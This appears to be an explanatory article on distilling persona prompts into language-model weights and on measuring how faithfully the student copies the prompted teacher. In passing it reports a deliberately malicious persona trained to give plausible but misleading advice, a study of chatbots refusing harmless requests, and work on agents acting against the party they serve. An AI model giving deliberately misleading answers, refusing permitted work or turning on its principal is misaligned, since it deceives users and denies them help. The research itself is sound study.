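# How faithfully a model trained on persona-prompted outputs reproduces the prompted behavior

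## What does it mean to distill a persona prompt into a model?

A large language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay the same for every user. A developer can change the model's behavior by changing either the text or the weights.

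Changing the text a model reads is easier than training the model to behave differently. Most chat products put a passage called the system prompt before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) reprints one from ChatGPT that gives the model's name and maker, asks for short answers and states the current date. Some system prompts, called persona prompts, also describe a character for the model to speak and act as, including its voice, traits, values and claims about itself. Without the persona prompt, the model starts the next conversation in its ordinary manner.

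Context distillation moves the effect of a persona prompt into a model's weights. The developer runs a model with the prompt, collects its outputs, and trains a model to produce the same outputs without the prompt. The first model is the prompted teacher, and the second is the distilled student. Fidelity is how closely the student's behavior without the prompt matches the teacher's behavior with it on a specified set of inputs.

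### The training loop

Thinking Machines' *Prompt Distillation*, a documentation page from an AI company that offers model training as a service, gives the recipe in two stages: a teacher answers a set of queries with the prompt in place, then a student learns to predict those answers without it. For a persona, the steps come to this:

1. Collect user messages, the distillation prompts. They can come from a public data set, from the developer's own pen or from another language model.
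2. Put the persona prompt before each message and let the teacher answer. The answers come out in character.
3. Throw the persona prompt away. What remains is a pile of pairs, each a plain user message and an in-character answer, with nothing on the page to explain the character.
4. Show the student each message alone and adjust its weights so that the in-character answer becomes more probable.

In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) distilled a prompt that makes a model "always sad" in this way. Without the prompt, the original model gave cheerful words when asked for seven words beginning with C. After training, it gave gloomy ones, still without the prompt. They left the original weights unchanged and trained an adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights that holds the changes from training and that a developer can scale or remove.

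The student can learn from the teacher's sampled text or from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information per example.

The student can also keep a short prompt. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) distills task instructions and worked examples rather than personas. It uses separate templates for the teacher's and student's inputs, and the student's template usually keeps a minimal description of the task. *OSPD* (2026) does something similar with personas. The teacher sees a character profile of about 2,000 tokens, with background, relationships and sample dialogue, while the student sees a summary of about 100 tokens with the name and core traits. Because this student still relies on a prompt, its fidelity is a different quantity from that of a student with no prompt.

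### The objective

Write c for the persona prompt, x for a user message and y for an answer. Let P₀ be the original model and P the student. The aim of context distillation, in the form that Mu and colleagues give it, is to make this quantity as small as possible:

E_x [ KL( P₀(y | c, x) ‖ P(y | x) ) ]

P₀(y | c, x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to message x when the persona prompt c is present. P(y | x) is the probability that the student gives the same answer with the message alone. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are the same. E_x is the expected value, or average, over the messages x.

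The divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions over whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers that the teacher writes. So in practice, training compares next-token probabilities one position at a time. In an invented example, a user asks how the model's day was, and the sad teacher begins its answer with "Awful" 90% of the time and "Fine" 10% of the time. A student that still gives each word a 50% chance has a divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, at that token. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero when the student matches the teacher's probabilities.

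That sum is weighted by the teacher's probabilities, so a student learning a persona is penalized heavily if it rarely gives an answer the teacher gives often, but only lightly if it keeps a small chance of giving an answer the teacher never gives. If the teacher always answers "Awful" and the student does so 95 percent of the time, the divergence is only about 0.05, whatever the student answers in the remaining 5 percent.

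The E_x at the front matters more, because it averages only over the messages the developer collected. A student could reach zero loss on those messages and behave in any way on others. If all the distillation prompts are short factual questions in English, training puts no direct pressure on how sad the student sounds when it answers a request for computer code, in the tenth turn of a long conversation, or under a system prompt that a business adds later. The student may well behave correctly in those cases anyway, since neural networks generalize.

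A similar limit applies within each answer. In off-policy training, the student practices on text that the teacher wrote. When the student later writes on its own, it may open slightly differently and then have to continue a partial text that the teacher rarely produces and training rarely covered. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives this as the reason for on-policy training, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the corrections. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to distill optimized system prompts, which concern task performance more than character. It also swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence, which heavily penalizes the student for text that the prompted teacher would be unlikely to write.

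A developer can also add a loss term that discourages the student from changing on other prompts. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* when they distilled facts from documents into Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They mixed in unrelated instructions and penalized the student for diverging on these from the original model without the context. Doing this for all unrelated questions would make little sense for a persona, which is supposed to show on those too. It would make sense for a persona that should not show on certain subjects, if the developer can list them beforehand.

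### The origin: fourteen conversations and a counting experiment

The method comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They had language models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, trained to predict web pages, books and code, and they wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Their prompt demonstrated such an assistant through 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in total, in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, before they had built any tests. A model that continues this text also continues the assistant's character. The prompted models often avoided harmful behavior, even though no conversation shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

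When Askell and colleagues placed the prompt at the start of a sequence, it left about 1,500 tokens of the models' 8,192-token context window for everything else.

Training the model directly on the 14 conversations would have a different effect from distilling the prompt, as Askell and colleagues explain with a toy experiment. A language model shown the numbers 1 through 63 will assign a very high probability to 64 as the next token. If the model is instead trained on that list and then started with no context, it will have learned that such lists are common, and it will continue a count very confidently if someone starts one. But however long the training runs, it never learns that the text should open with 64, 65.

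Conditioning on a text means predicting what follows it, whereas training on the text makes similar text more likely in general. Training on the persona's conversations therefore teaches the model that such conversations are common, while the prompt puts the model in the position of having just finished 14 of them as that assistant. The developer wants to make the prompted state permanent. Training on so few examples also risks overfitting, where the model memorizes them at the expense of its other abilities.

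Context distillation avoids both problems by training a model to match the prompted model's predictions. In 2021, Askell and colleagues did this with existing text, rather than having the teacher write answers as in the loop above. Half of the text was general pretraining data, and half was questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange, with the answers labeled as the assistant's. They put the 4,600-word prompt before each piece of text, ran the 52-billion-parameter model over the result, and stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens at every position, with all other tokens combined into a 51st category. They then trained models of all sizes to match these probabilities without the prompt. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of their tests, though not all.

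The "helpful, honest and harmless" persona that Askell and colleagues distilled in 2021 was thin by later standards. But they suggested applying the technique repeatedly, and compared this to giving the model "a long-term memory or pseudo-identity".

### Self-distillation and the separate teacher

Ordinary distillation uses a large model to teach a smaller one. In context distillation, Snell and colleagues point out, the teacher and student start with the same weights and differ only in the text they see, which makes it a form of self-distillation. Kujanpää and colleagues use a single network for both roles, with an adapter switched off for the teacher and on for the student. The adapter starts at zero, so the two roles begin as the same model.

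Fidelity can be measured most cleanly when the teacher and student are the same model. The persona prompt is then the only initial difference between them, so any gap that remains after training is a shortfall in transferring the prompt. With a separate teacher, the student also has to copy the teacher's habits, such as its sentence length, stock phrases and way of laying out an answer. Kujanpää and colleagues warn that training may then go into imitating style rather than learning content, and that a stronger teacher may set examples the student lacks the ability to follow.

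The literature does not always separate self-distillation from distillation between different models. Thinking Machines uses the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as teacher and student in its worked example, a language-labeling task, but notes that the two can differ. In the founding experiment, the 52-billion-parameter model taught students of every size, so only the largest student was learning from itself.

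The best-documented public attempt to train rich personas uses a separate teacher. AI companies publish little about character training, the part of training that gives an assistant its personality. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built an open version. They trained 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones, into each of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. Their pipeline has three stages.

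The researchers hand-wrote a constitution for each persona, consisting of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution includes a line about not being afraid to tease gently, as long as the teasing stays respectful. These statements are the main part of the persona prompt.

**Preference training on the teacher's answers.** The teacher is GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model from a different developer. Its system prompt gives it a name, lists the constitution's traits as its own, and instructs it not to disclose or comment on them. The teacher answers general prompts and others that the researchers devised, partly with another model's help, to bring out each trait. The student answers the same prompts with no persona instructions. The researchers then train the student with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair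 relative to the other. The teacher's answer is always the preferred one and the student's own answer the rejected one. The training data leave out the system prompt and the teacher's reasoning, as in the basic loop.

**Self-reflection and self-interaction.** The researchers then put the constitution back in the newly trained student's system prompt and had it write about itself. It answered ten questions, such as writing a letter to an old version of itself or describing its drives, 1,000 times each, producing 10,000 self-reflections. They also had the model talk to a copy of itself in 2,000 ten-turn conversations. They then trained the student again on all 12,000 texts, without the constitution. In one reflection, a Llama model with the nonchalant persona expanded its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", which was not in any constitution.

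The second stage is related to the context distillation objective in the last section but is not a pure case of it. DPO rewards the student for moving away from its own answers toward GLM's, without separating the differences caused by the persona from those caused by GLM being a different model. Added penalties limit how far the student moves. The third stage is closer to the original idea, since the same model writes the reflections with the prompt and then learns to produce them without it. But Maiya and colleagues wanted the texts to add details of character beyond the constitution, not to copy the prompted behavior, and the texts do describe traits that the system prompt says to keep quiet about.

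Faithfulness could also be measured against either of two models. One is GLM 4.5 Air under the persona prompt, which wrote the answers. The other is the small model under the same prompt, which a developer would otherwise have deployed. Maiya and colleagues compare their trained models with the small models under the prompt. This comparison is more useful in practice, but it does not measure how well the students reproduced their teacher.

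### Why developers distill personas, and why they may not want an exact copy

One reason to distill a persona prompt is to save computation. Without special measures, the model has to process the prompt again for every request, and the computation needed for attention, the step that relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the text's length. Storing the intermediate results avoids some of this work, though Mu and colleagues note that storage has its own overhead, which grows with the number of prompts. In one experiment by Snell and colleagues, an 11-billion-parameter student model learned to work without its task instructions and then needed about 11 times fewer tokens than the teacher. A prompt also takes up room that the user's documents and the conversation could fill. The 4,600-word prompt of 2021 was an extreme case. Models can now read far longer texts, so this matters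 less than it did, except when small models are given long character profiles.

The other motive is persistence. Bhargava and colleagues cite evidence that a prompt's influence fades as the text after it grows, which for a persona means persona drift, and they present distillation as a remedy. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on this kind of training and worked on *Open Character Training*, ranks the ways of controlling a model's character by effect and effort. Lambert puts prompting at the bottom, saying it "gets shockingly far, but not stable". Training is at the top and is supposed to give the model a stable base persona for every conversation.

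However, distillation is less flexible than prompting. Anyone can edit a prompt in a minute, but distilling a new one requires another round of training.

Wanting a persona to persist conflicts with strict fidelity to the prompted model. A prompted model will often drop its persona when a user tells it to stop role-playing. Maiya and colleagues count it as a success that their trained models kept the persona under such instructions more often than prompted ones did. An exact copy of the prompted model would have done worse on that test.

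Maiya and colleagues also wanted better writing than prompting gave them. A language model acting as judge rated the character-trained model's answers more coherent than the prompted model's in 89 percent of comparisons for Llama, 93 percent for Qwen and 57 percent for Gemma. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the same model whose answers the students had been trained to prefer, so some of that margin may reflect a bias toward its own style. Maiya and colleagues warn of possible bias and circularity from using models as judges. Even so, they were clearly trying to improve on the prompted behavior, and a student that reproduced its overacting would have fallen short of that aim.

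Some of what a prompt does should not be distilled into the weights. The ChatGPT prompt that Mu and colleagues reprint contains the current date, and a student that learned this line would have the wrong date the next day. Prompts can also make a model worse at some tasks. In the 2021 experiments, the 14 conversations made the smaller models worse at writing Python code, and a perfect student would reproduce this weakness along with the intended behavior.

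*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) addresses this last difficulty for prompts that cast the model as an expert. It describes context distillation as avoiding the overhead of the prompt but causing "permanent behavioral drift", since the distilled persona is present whether or not it suits the request. It proposes a gate that turns on the distilled behavior for some requests and leaves the rest to the original model. On those remaining requests, the student differs by design from a teacher that is always prompted.

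## How can a distilled model be compared with the prompted one?

Some researchers compare the probabilities that a distilled student and its prompted teacher assign to words, and others compare what the two models write. The student can match the teacher on one test and differ from it on another. For example, the models may give almost the same probability to every word of a reply, even though only the teacher would have opened that reply with a joke. Or they may be equally funny on average but joke with different people.

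### Comparing probabilities

KL divergence works as a measure as well as a training objective. Suppose a humorous teacher opens a reply with a joking word 80 percent of the time and a plain word 20 percent of the time, while the student's figures are 60 and 40 percent. The divergence at that token is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.230 − 0.139 ≈ 0.09 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Small divergences add up over successive tokens. Someone trying to tell which of the two models wrote the teacher's text gains 0.09 nats of evidence, on average, from each choice like this one. Fifty such choices give about 4.6 nats, or odds of roughly 100 to 1 in favor of the teacher. Swapping the two distributions in the formula gives 0.10 instead, so a published figure should include its direction.

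Most figures are averages over a whole reply. *Instruct, Not Answer* defines the average per-token divergence for a reply y of |y| tokens. With a persona prompt c on the teacher's side only, it reads

(1/|y|) × Σ_i KL( P₀(· | c, x, y_<i) ‖ P(· | x, y_<i) )

where y_<i is the part of the reply before token i. At each position both models continue the same partial reply, and in the usual version the teacher wrote it.

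Averaging the divergence over the teacher's replies can hide a student's failure to adopt the persona by itself. Suppose a 100-token reply opens with a joke, and the student diverges from the teacher by 2 nats on the token that starts the joke but matches it exactly on the other 99. The average is only 0.02 nats. Yet the student may match on those 99 tokens because the joke is already in the text, since even a model with a weak persona tends to continue in the tone of the text so far. If this student wrote its own reply, it would start in a plain tone and continue that way. Measuring the divergence on replies that the student writes, as Ye and colleagues do during training, would expose the problem.

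*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) gives two more reasons for caution, from an experiment on problem solving rather than personas. An untrained model wrote two answers to each of 600 problems. The researchers then computed how far each of five hints, placed in the teacher's context, moved the probabilities of those answers. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the hint that moved them furthest on average did not give the best peak results after training. Near the final answer, which of two hints had the larger effect depended on the size of the model, which an average over all tokens does not show.

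KL also requires the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) distills a prompt meant to keep an AI agent loyal to the party it works for. It could not compute KL with a Claude model as teacher for this reason, so it used the open model Qwen3-32B and kept the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Askell and colleagues kept 50 and merged the rest into one category. Merging categories can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. If the teacher puts its last 5 percent of probability on pirate slang and the student puts it on ordinary words, the merged comparison misses that difference.

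Comparing the probabilities of whole texts takes less computation. The researcher computes the log-likelihood of each reply in a set (the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the full text) under both models and checks how closely the two sets of values correlate, as Bhargava and colleagues did for their sad persona. A high correlation means that texts that are unlikely under one model tend to be unlikely under the other.

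Reply length alone can produce that correlation. Each extra token lowers a text's likelihood under any model, so across a mix of short and long replies, the likelihoods from two models will correlate fairly well even if the models have different characters. An ordinary correlation is also unaffected by a constant offset, such as a student's log-likelihood being 10 nats below the teacher's for every in-character reply. Some papers instead use r² to mean the coefficient of determination, which penalizes an offset and can be negative.

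### Comparing what the models write

Accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, is the easiest comparison to run. It can show that training damaged an ability, or that a prompt's effect on an ability survived distillation. But two models that each answer 80 percent of the questions correctly may miss different questions. If they have no misses in common, then on 40 percent of the test one model is right and the other is wrong.

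Lower accuracy can also be faithful to the persona. Maiya and colleagues gave their deliberately malicious persona a constitution that calls for plausible but misleading advice. When they trained it into Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 67.4 to 53.9 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, and from 45.9 to 34.1 percent on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. They suggest that the drop may be by design. Testing this would require the score of the original Llama model with the constitution in its prompt, but they ran the benchmarks only on the models before and after training. If the prompted model also scored about 54 on MMLU, that would mean the student copied its persona well, while a score of 67 would mean training did damage that the prompt does not.

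Character itself is usually measured with a trait score from an LLM judge. The judge uses a rubric to rate how strongly a response shows a trait such as humor or warmth, often from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. *Persona Cartography* (2026) instead scores the change in a trait, where 0 is no change and 100 percent is the greatest possible increase. It trains adapters that raise or lower one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and reports results mainly for Llama 3.1 8B. Each adapter changed its own trait most, but the traits were not completely independent of one another. A fidelity test therefore also needs to score traits the persona prompt never mentions, because a student could match the teacher's humor and still be more anxious than the teacher.

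A persona classifier gives a coarser comparison, because it only identifies which persona a response sounds like. Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small model for reading text, to sort responses into their 11 personas, and used it to check which models stayed in character after users told them to stop role-playing. The classifier had no category for the ordinary assistant, so it assigned even a reply with no persona to one of the 11. A caricature also counts as a success, because exaggerated sarcasm is easy to recognize. The same trait looked different in each model they tested, so the researchers trained a separate classifier for each, which makes scores for Llama and Qwen hard to compare.

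A classifier trained to tell the student's replies from the teacher's could measure fidelity more directly. Accuracy near 50 percent on new replies would mean that the classifier could not tell them apart. If accuracy were well above 50 percent, the replies would differ in some way, but the difference might have nothing to do with character.

Askell and colleagues ran into that problem with an automatic toxicity detector. Their prompted and distilled models sometimes followed an answer by writing the human's next message, typically a cheerful thank-you. These messages lowered the toxicity score by more than the prompt or the distillation did. The researchers had to block the models from starting a human turn to get meaningful scores.

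Askell and colleagues also had contractors in the United States compare the models. The contractors chatted with two models at once and picked the more helpful and honest reply to each message. The interface randomized the position of the replies and slowed both models to the speed of the slower one, so that speed would not reveal which model was larger. Across all pairs of models, they collected about 6,000 comparisons. In their table of win rates, the prompted model beats its distilled version 54 percent of the time at both 13 and 52 billion parameters, while their text gives about 53 percent. They call this weak evidence that distillation made the model somewhat worse.

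The 54 percent win rate may understate the difference between the prompted and distilled models. The same contractors preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one only 55 percent of the time, with the full prompt on both. Askell and colleagues do not believe those two models were equally capable, and they attribute the narrow margin to the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. Chance could also have affected the win rates. If a pair of models had 500 comparisons, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points.

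A preference test also measures how much readers like each persona. They may like two quite different personas equally well, which would give the same 50 percent result as a perfect copy.

### What an average hides

A prompted teacher might score 4 out of 5 for humor on small talk and 1 when a user writes about a death in the family, while the student scores 2.5 on both. Comparing only their average scores would miss that the student doesn't adjust its humor to the situation.

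| Message | Teacher's humor | Student's humor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Bereavement | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The student's average humor score exactly matches the prompted model's, even though its score differs on every message. The student is less humorous than the prompted model on small talk and more humorous on bereavement, and these errors cancel in the average. Reporting only mean humor would therefore make the student look like a perfect copy. Averaging the absolute gaps on each message instead gives an error of 1.5 points, which is large on a five-point scale.

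Even the average of the per-message gaps depends on which messages are in the test. If 95 of 100 test messages are small talk and the student matches the prompted model on those, a gap of 1.5 on the other five gives an average of less than 0.1. Reporting the gap separately for each kind of message avoids this.

### The baselines behind a fidelity claim

The student's score has to be compared with the starting model's scores both with and without the persona prompt. Suppose the prompted model scores 4.0 for humor and the student 3.3. If the unprompted model scores 1.2, training recovered 75 percent of the prompt's effect. If the unprompted model already scores 3.2, training recovered only about 13 percent, and the student is close to the prompted model mainly because the prompt had little effect.

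Judging fidelity also requires a noise floor, which is the difference one would measure between the teacher and a perfect copy of it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the teacher's answers to the same message vary, and so do the judge's scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the scores of two independent answers from the teacher differ by about 0.56 points on average. A student with a per-message gap of 0.6 would then be almost as close to the teacher as a perfect copy would be. Averaging the scores of ten answers per message from each model before comparing them lowers the floor to about 0.18.

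Some measures have a simpler floor. The teacher's KL divergence from itself is exactly zero, and a preference test between the teacher and an identical copy should come out at 50 percent. For a ranking or a correlation, the corresponding figure is the agreement between two separate runs of the teacher. If that agreement is below 1, it limits how high a student could score.

Published tests tend to include some of these comparisons and leave out others, even within one paper.

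| Test | What went into which model | Prompted starting model | Unprompted starting model | Prompted model against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference, Askell and colleagues | 14 conversations, into models of 13 and 52 billion parameters | Yes | No | No |
| Sentiment score, Bhargava and colleagues | "Always sad" prompt, into an adapter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coherence, Maiya and colleagues | 11 personas, into models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | Yes | No | No |
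| Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, Maiya and colleagues | Flourishing, loving and malicious personas, into the same models | No | Yes | No |
| Trait rankings, Maiya and colleagues | The same three personas and models | No | Yes | No |

Askell and colleagues left out the unprompted model because it had not been trained as an assistant and, without the prompt, would rarely have kept to a dialogue format.

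*OSPD* distills profiles of fictional characters into Qwen 2.5 7B, and the student keeps a short character summary. The paper reports an "Internalization Ratio", the model's performance with the summary divided by its performance with the full profile. A ratio near 1 means that the model barely needs the full profile, but the model may still play the character poorly. For example, a model that scores 2 out of 5 with either text has a ratio of 1. A model that scores 3.6 with the summary and 4 with the full profile plays the character far better, but its ratio is only 0.9. Interpreting the ratio therefore requires both raw scores. It also requires the untrained model's score with the summary, because that model may score fairly well from the name alone if the character is famous.

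### Asking the model about itself

A simple way to compare the two personas is to ask the prompted teacher and the distilled student the same questions, such as whether they enjoy teasing people or avoid conflict. A persona includes claims about itself, so these answers are part of what the student should reproduce. Problems arise when researchers treat the answers as evidence of how the model behaves.

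*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how language models describe themselves with how they behave, without giving them personas. Earlier studies had used human personality tests, which may not fit language models, so Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. The models then wrote 2,500 replies to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them.

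The questionnaire passed the standard internal checks, with stable answers and five clear groups of traits, but it barely predicted behavior. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it far more guarded. Only verbosity showed a moderate correlation, 0.40, and with 25 models that figure is uncertain. Contreras also found that direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders.

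Persona prompts may widen the gap between how a model describes itself and how it behaves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found that giving a model a persona moved its self-reports in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on its behavior in tasks. A teacher can also take its questionnaire answers directly from its persona prompt. A student that gives the same answers has learned the prompt's claims, but a researcher still has to check whether it acts on them as much, or as little, as the teacher does. In the *Personascope* project (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues found versions of one persona that introduced themselves almost identically but behaved very differently. The versions' scores also changed with the wording of the questions.

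### Ranking traits by forced choice

Maiya and colleagues give the model a choice between two traits and infer which it chose from what it writes next, instead of relying on self-reports. They call this approach revealed preference.

A system prompt tells the assistant to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and to keep to it for the whole conversation without naming or explaining its choice. The two traits are drawn at random from a list of 144 single words. The assistant then replies to a real user's message from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GLM 4.5 Air, which was also the teacher model, reads the reply and decides which trait the assistant picked.

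The researchers collected 25,000 such judgments and converted them into Elo scores. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the difference between two players' scores predicts how often one beats the other, and a difference of 100 points corresponds to a 64 percent win rate. Here the players are traits, and the trait the model adopts wins. The list allows 10,296 different pairs, so each pair was judged about 2.4 times on average, and each trait appears in about 350 comparisons. To see how stable the rankings were, the researchers repeated the test with three instructions, which told the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the trait that felt most like itself, or a trait at random.

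Before training, the three small models favored different traits. Qwen 2.5 7B tended to be methodical and formal, Llama 3.1 8B was more often colloquial, and Gemma 3 4B was excitable, enthusiastic and even anxious. The average Spearman correlation between their trait rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training with the loving persona. The scores also spread out, so the models favored some traits and avoided others more strongly.

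The test showed differences between similar personas. The loving persona and the flourishing persona, which puts the good of humanity first, both made arrogance less likely. But the flourishing persona became more concerned with ethics and less inclined to flatter, while the loving one became gentler and more contemplative. The malicious persona became more argumentative and less remorseful. Training also suppressed traits opposed to the persona, although the constitutions mostly describe what the assistant should be. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of a constitution as well as its wording.

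All of these results compare a trained model with its untrained version or with other trained models. They don't include test scores for the small models with the constitution in their prompt, or for GLM as the teacher. The correlation between the three students rose from 0.44 to 0.87, which shows that three different models moved toward a common ranking of traits. That ranking could be the prompted model's, or it could be an exaggerated version that all three learned from the same teacher's answers. The correlation would be just as high in either case.

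To test fidelity with this method, the researcher would prompt the starting model with the constitution, put it through the same 25,000 choices, and correlate its ranking with the student's. Repeating the prompted run would show how much the ranking varies by chance. Since Spearman correlation depends only on order, the researcher should also compare the spread of the scores. The two rankings could match perfectly even if the student preferred warmth to arrogance in 95 percent of choices and the prompted model did so in 70 percent.

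### How far to trust the judge

Almost all of these tests use a language model to score text, and several groups have checked such judges against people. The best result for persona traits comes from *PERSONA* (2026), which changes a model's personality by editing its internal activations while it runs. Three human experts scored 200 responses on a five-point scale without seeing how strongly the researchers had pushed each trait. Their scores correlated at 0.91 on average with those of the judge, GPT-4.1-mini. A second judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did about as well.

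*Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports exact agreement, a stricter test. One of the researchers scored 50 items in each of five settings using the judge's rubrics. On the quality of persona dialogue, the human and the judge gave the same score 64 percent of the time and were within one point of each other 94 percent of the time. On personality ratings, the figures were 62 and 88 percent. Coming within one point is not hard on a five-point scale, since a judge that always answered 3 would do so whenever the human chose 2, 3 or 4. One point is also about the size of the gap that researchers look for in a fidelity study.

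Other checks are easier to pass. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that two people, asked which response in each of 30 pairs was more evil, agreed with the judge on 28 and 29 of them. But in every pair, chosen by the researchers, the judge had scored one response below 20 out of 100 and the other above 70. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also used widely separated pairs, ten for each persona, with one response scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. These checks show that the judge can tell a strong persona from a weak one. They don't test whether it can detect the much smaller difference between a good student and its teacher, perhaps 65 against 75.

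Agreement also falls when the texts differ less. Contreras used three judges, none of which rated a model from its own company, and their ratings of the 25 models correlated with the human ratings at 0.51. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which concerns everyday tasks rather than personas, compared a judge's scores with those of three human raters. The correlation was 0.58 for image generation and about 0.16 for inventing acronyms, and it averaged 0.30 over three tasks. These studies measured different things in different ways, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, *PERSONA* used responses chosen to cover the full range of trait strength, which tends to raise a correlation.

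Random errors by a judge average out over many responses, and a constant bias does little harm because it shifts the teacher's and the student's scores equally. Errors are more serious when they depend on something that changed in training. Contreras found that judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. If a student writes shorter answers than its teacher, such a judge's ratings may show a change of character where people would notice little. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that the judge scored GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did, but Claude models only 0.16 points higher. This kind of bias matters most when the teacher and the student are models from different developers.

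The risk is greatest when the same model is teacher and judge, as GLM 4.5 Air was for Maiya and colleagues. Any bias toward its own style could affect both the trait rankings and the coherence verdicts. In the coherence test, the researchers kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. This removes a preference for whichever response comes first, but not a preference for GLM's style. Maiya and colleagues say that human raters and a second judge would strengthen their findings.

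Conclusions can depend on which judge scores the outputs. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* compared several ways of distilling its loyalty prompt into a version of Qwen3-8B that had already been fine-tuned. Training on token-level KL was the only method that reduced harmful behavior by a statistically significant amount according to the main judge (p = 0.011), but the reduction was not significant when another judge scored the results.

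However, agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because judges can share a bias. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of themselves on one group of traits, roughly how attentive and engaging they are, correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but at 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. The difference is only suggestive, since it rests on 25 models and a single test with p = 0.04, but it persisted when Contreras controlled for length and formatting. A researcher who checked a persona's self-description against LLM judges alone would have found good support for it, and adding more judges of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

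## How close is the match on prompts like those used in training?

A student should match its teacher most closely on new messages of the same kind as the distillation prompts, such as unseen trivia questions for a persona distilled on trivia. Any difference that remains on these messages is a residual gap in the strict sense, because an unfamiliar situation can't explain it.

In published experiments, student models have reproduced from 8 percent to 250 percent of a prompt's effect, though both extremes come from task prompts. For personas, the best-documented results are about half the effect in a small dialogue model from 2022 and nearly all of it in the "always sad" model from 2024.

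### The first comparisons

When Askell and colleagues distilled their 14 conversations in 2021, they measured toxicity in three versions of each model: one with no prompt, one with the conversations in its prompt, and one distilled. Each version continued 1,000 text openings from a public collection, half of them labeled toxic, and an automatic detector scored the continuations. After the non-toxic openings, prompting and distillation lowered toxicity by similar amounts. After the toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size, and in the largest models distillation again did about as well as prompting. Without prompting or distillation, toxicity rose with model size.

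Half of the distillation data was general pretraining text, so these student models had been trained to continue text. The toxicity detector is a crude measure, though, and Askell and colleagues point out that human annotators often disagree about what is toxic.

They also tested the models on Lambada, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage. Prompting and distillation both lowered accuracy a little at every model size. The causes may differ, since the prompt may distract the teacher while training may slightly damage the student, but this test can't distinguish between those explanations. How the researchers formatted the passages changed the scores far more than prompting or distillation did.

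The contractors preferred the prompted model to its distilled version only about 53 percent of the time. They also only slightly preferred the full prompt, which had 14 example conversations, to a shorter one with a single conversation.

### Two sets of figures for the sad persona

The "always sad" prompt gives a cleaner test because it asks for one obvious trait. Bhargava and colleagues scored the negative sentiment of the student's replies with a standard software toolkit. During training, the average score rose smoothly from the level of the unprompted model to about that of the prompted teacher.

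They also compared log-likelihoods on replies to unseen questions from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The paper gives two different results. According to the text, r² rose from −16.24 before training to 0.96 after it, but according to the caption of the figure plotting the same comparison, it rose from 0.69 to 0.98.

Since it is negative, the figure of −16.24 must be a coefficient of determination:

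R² = 1 − Σ(a_i − b_i)² / Σ(a_i − ā)²

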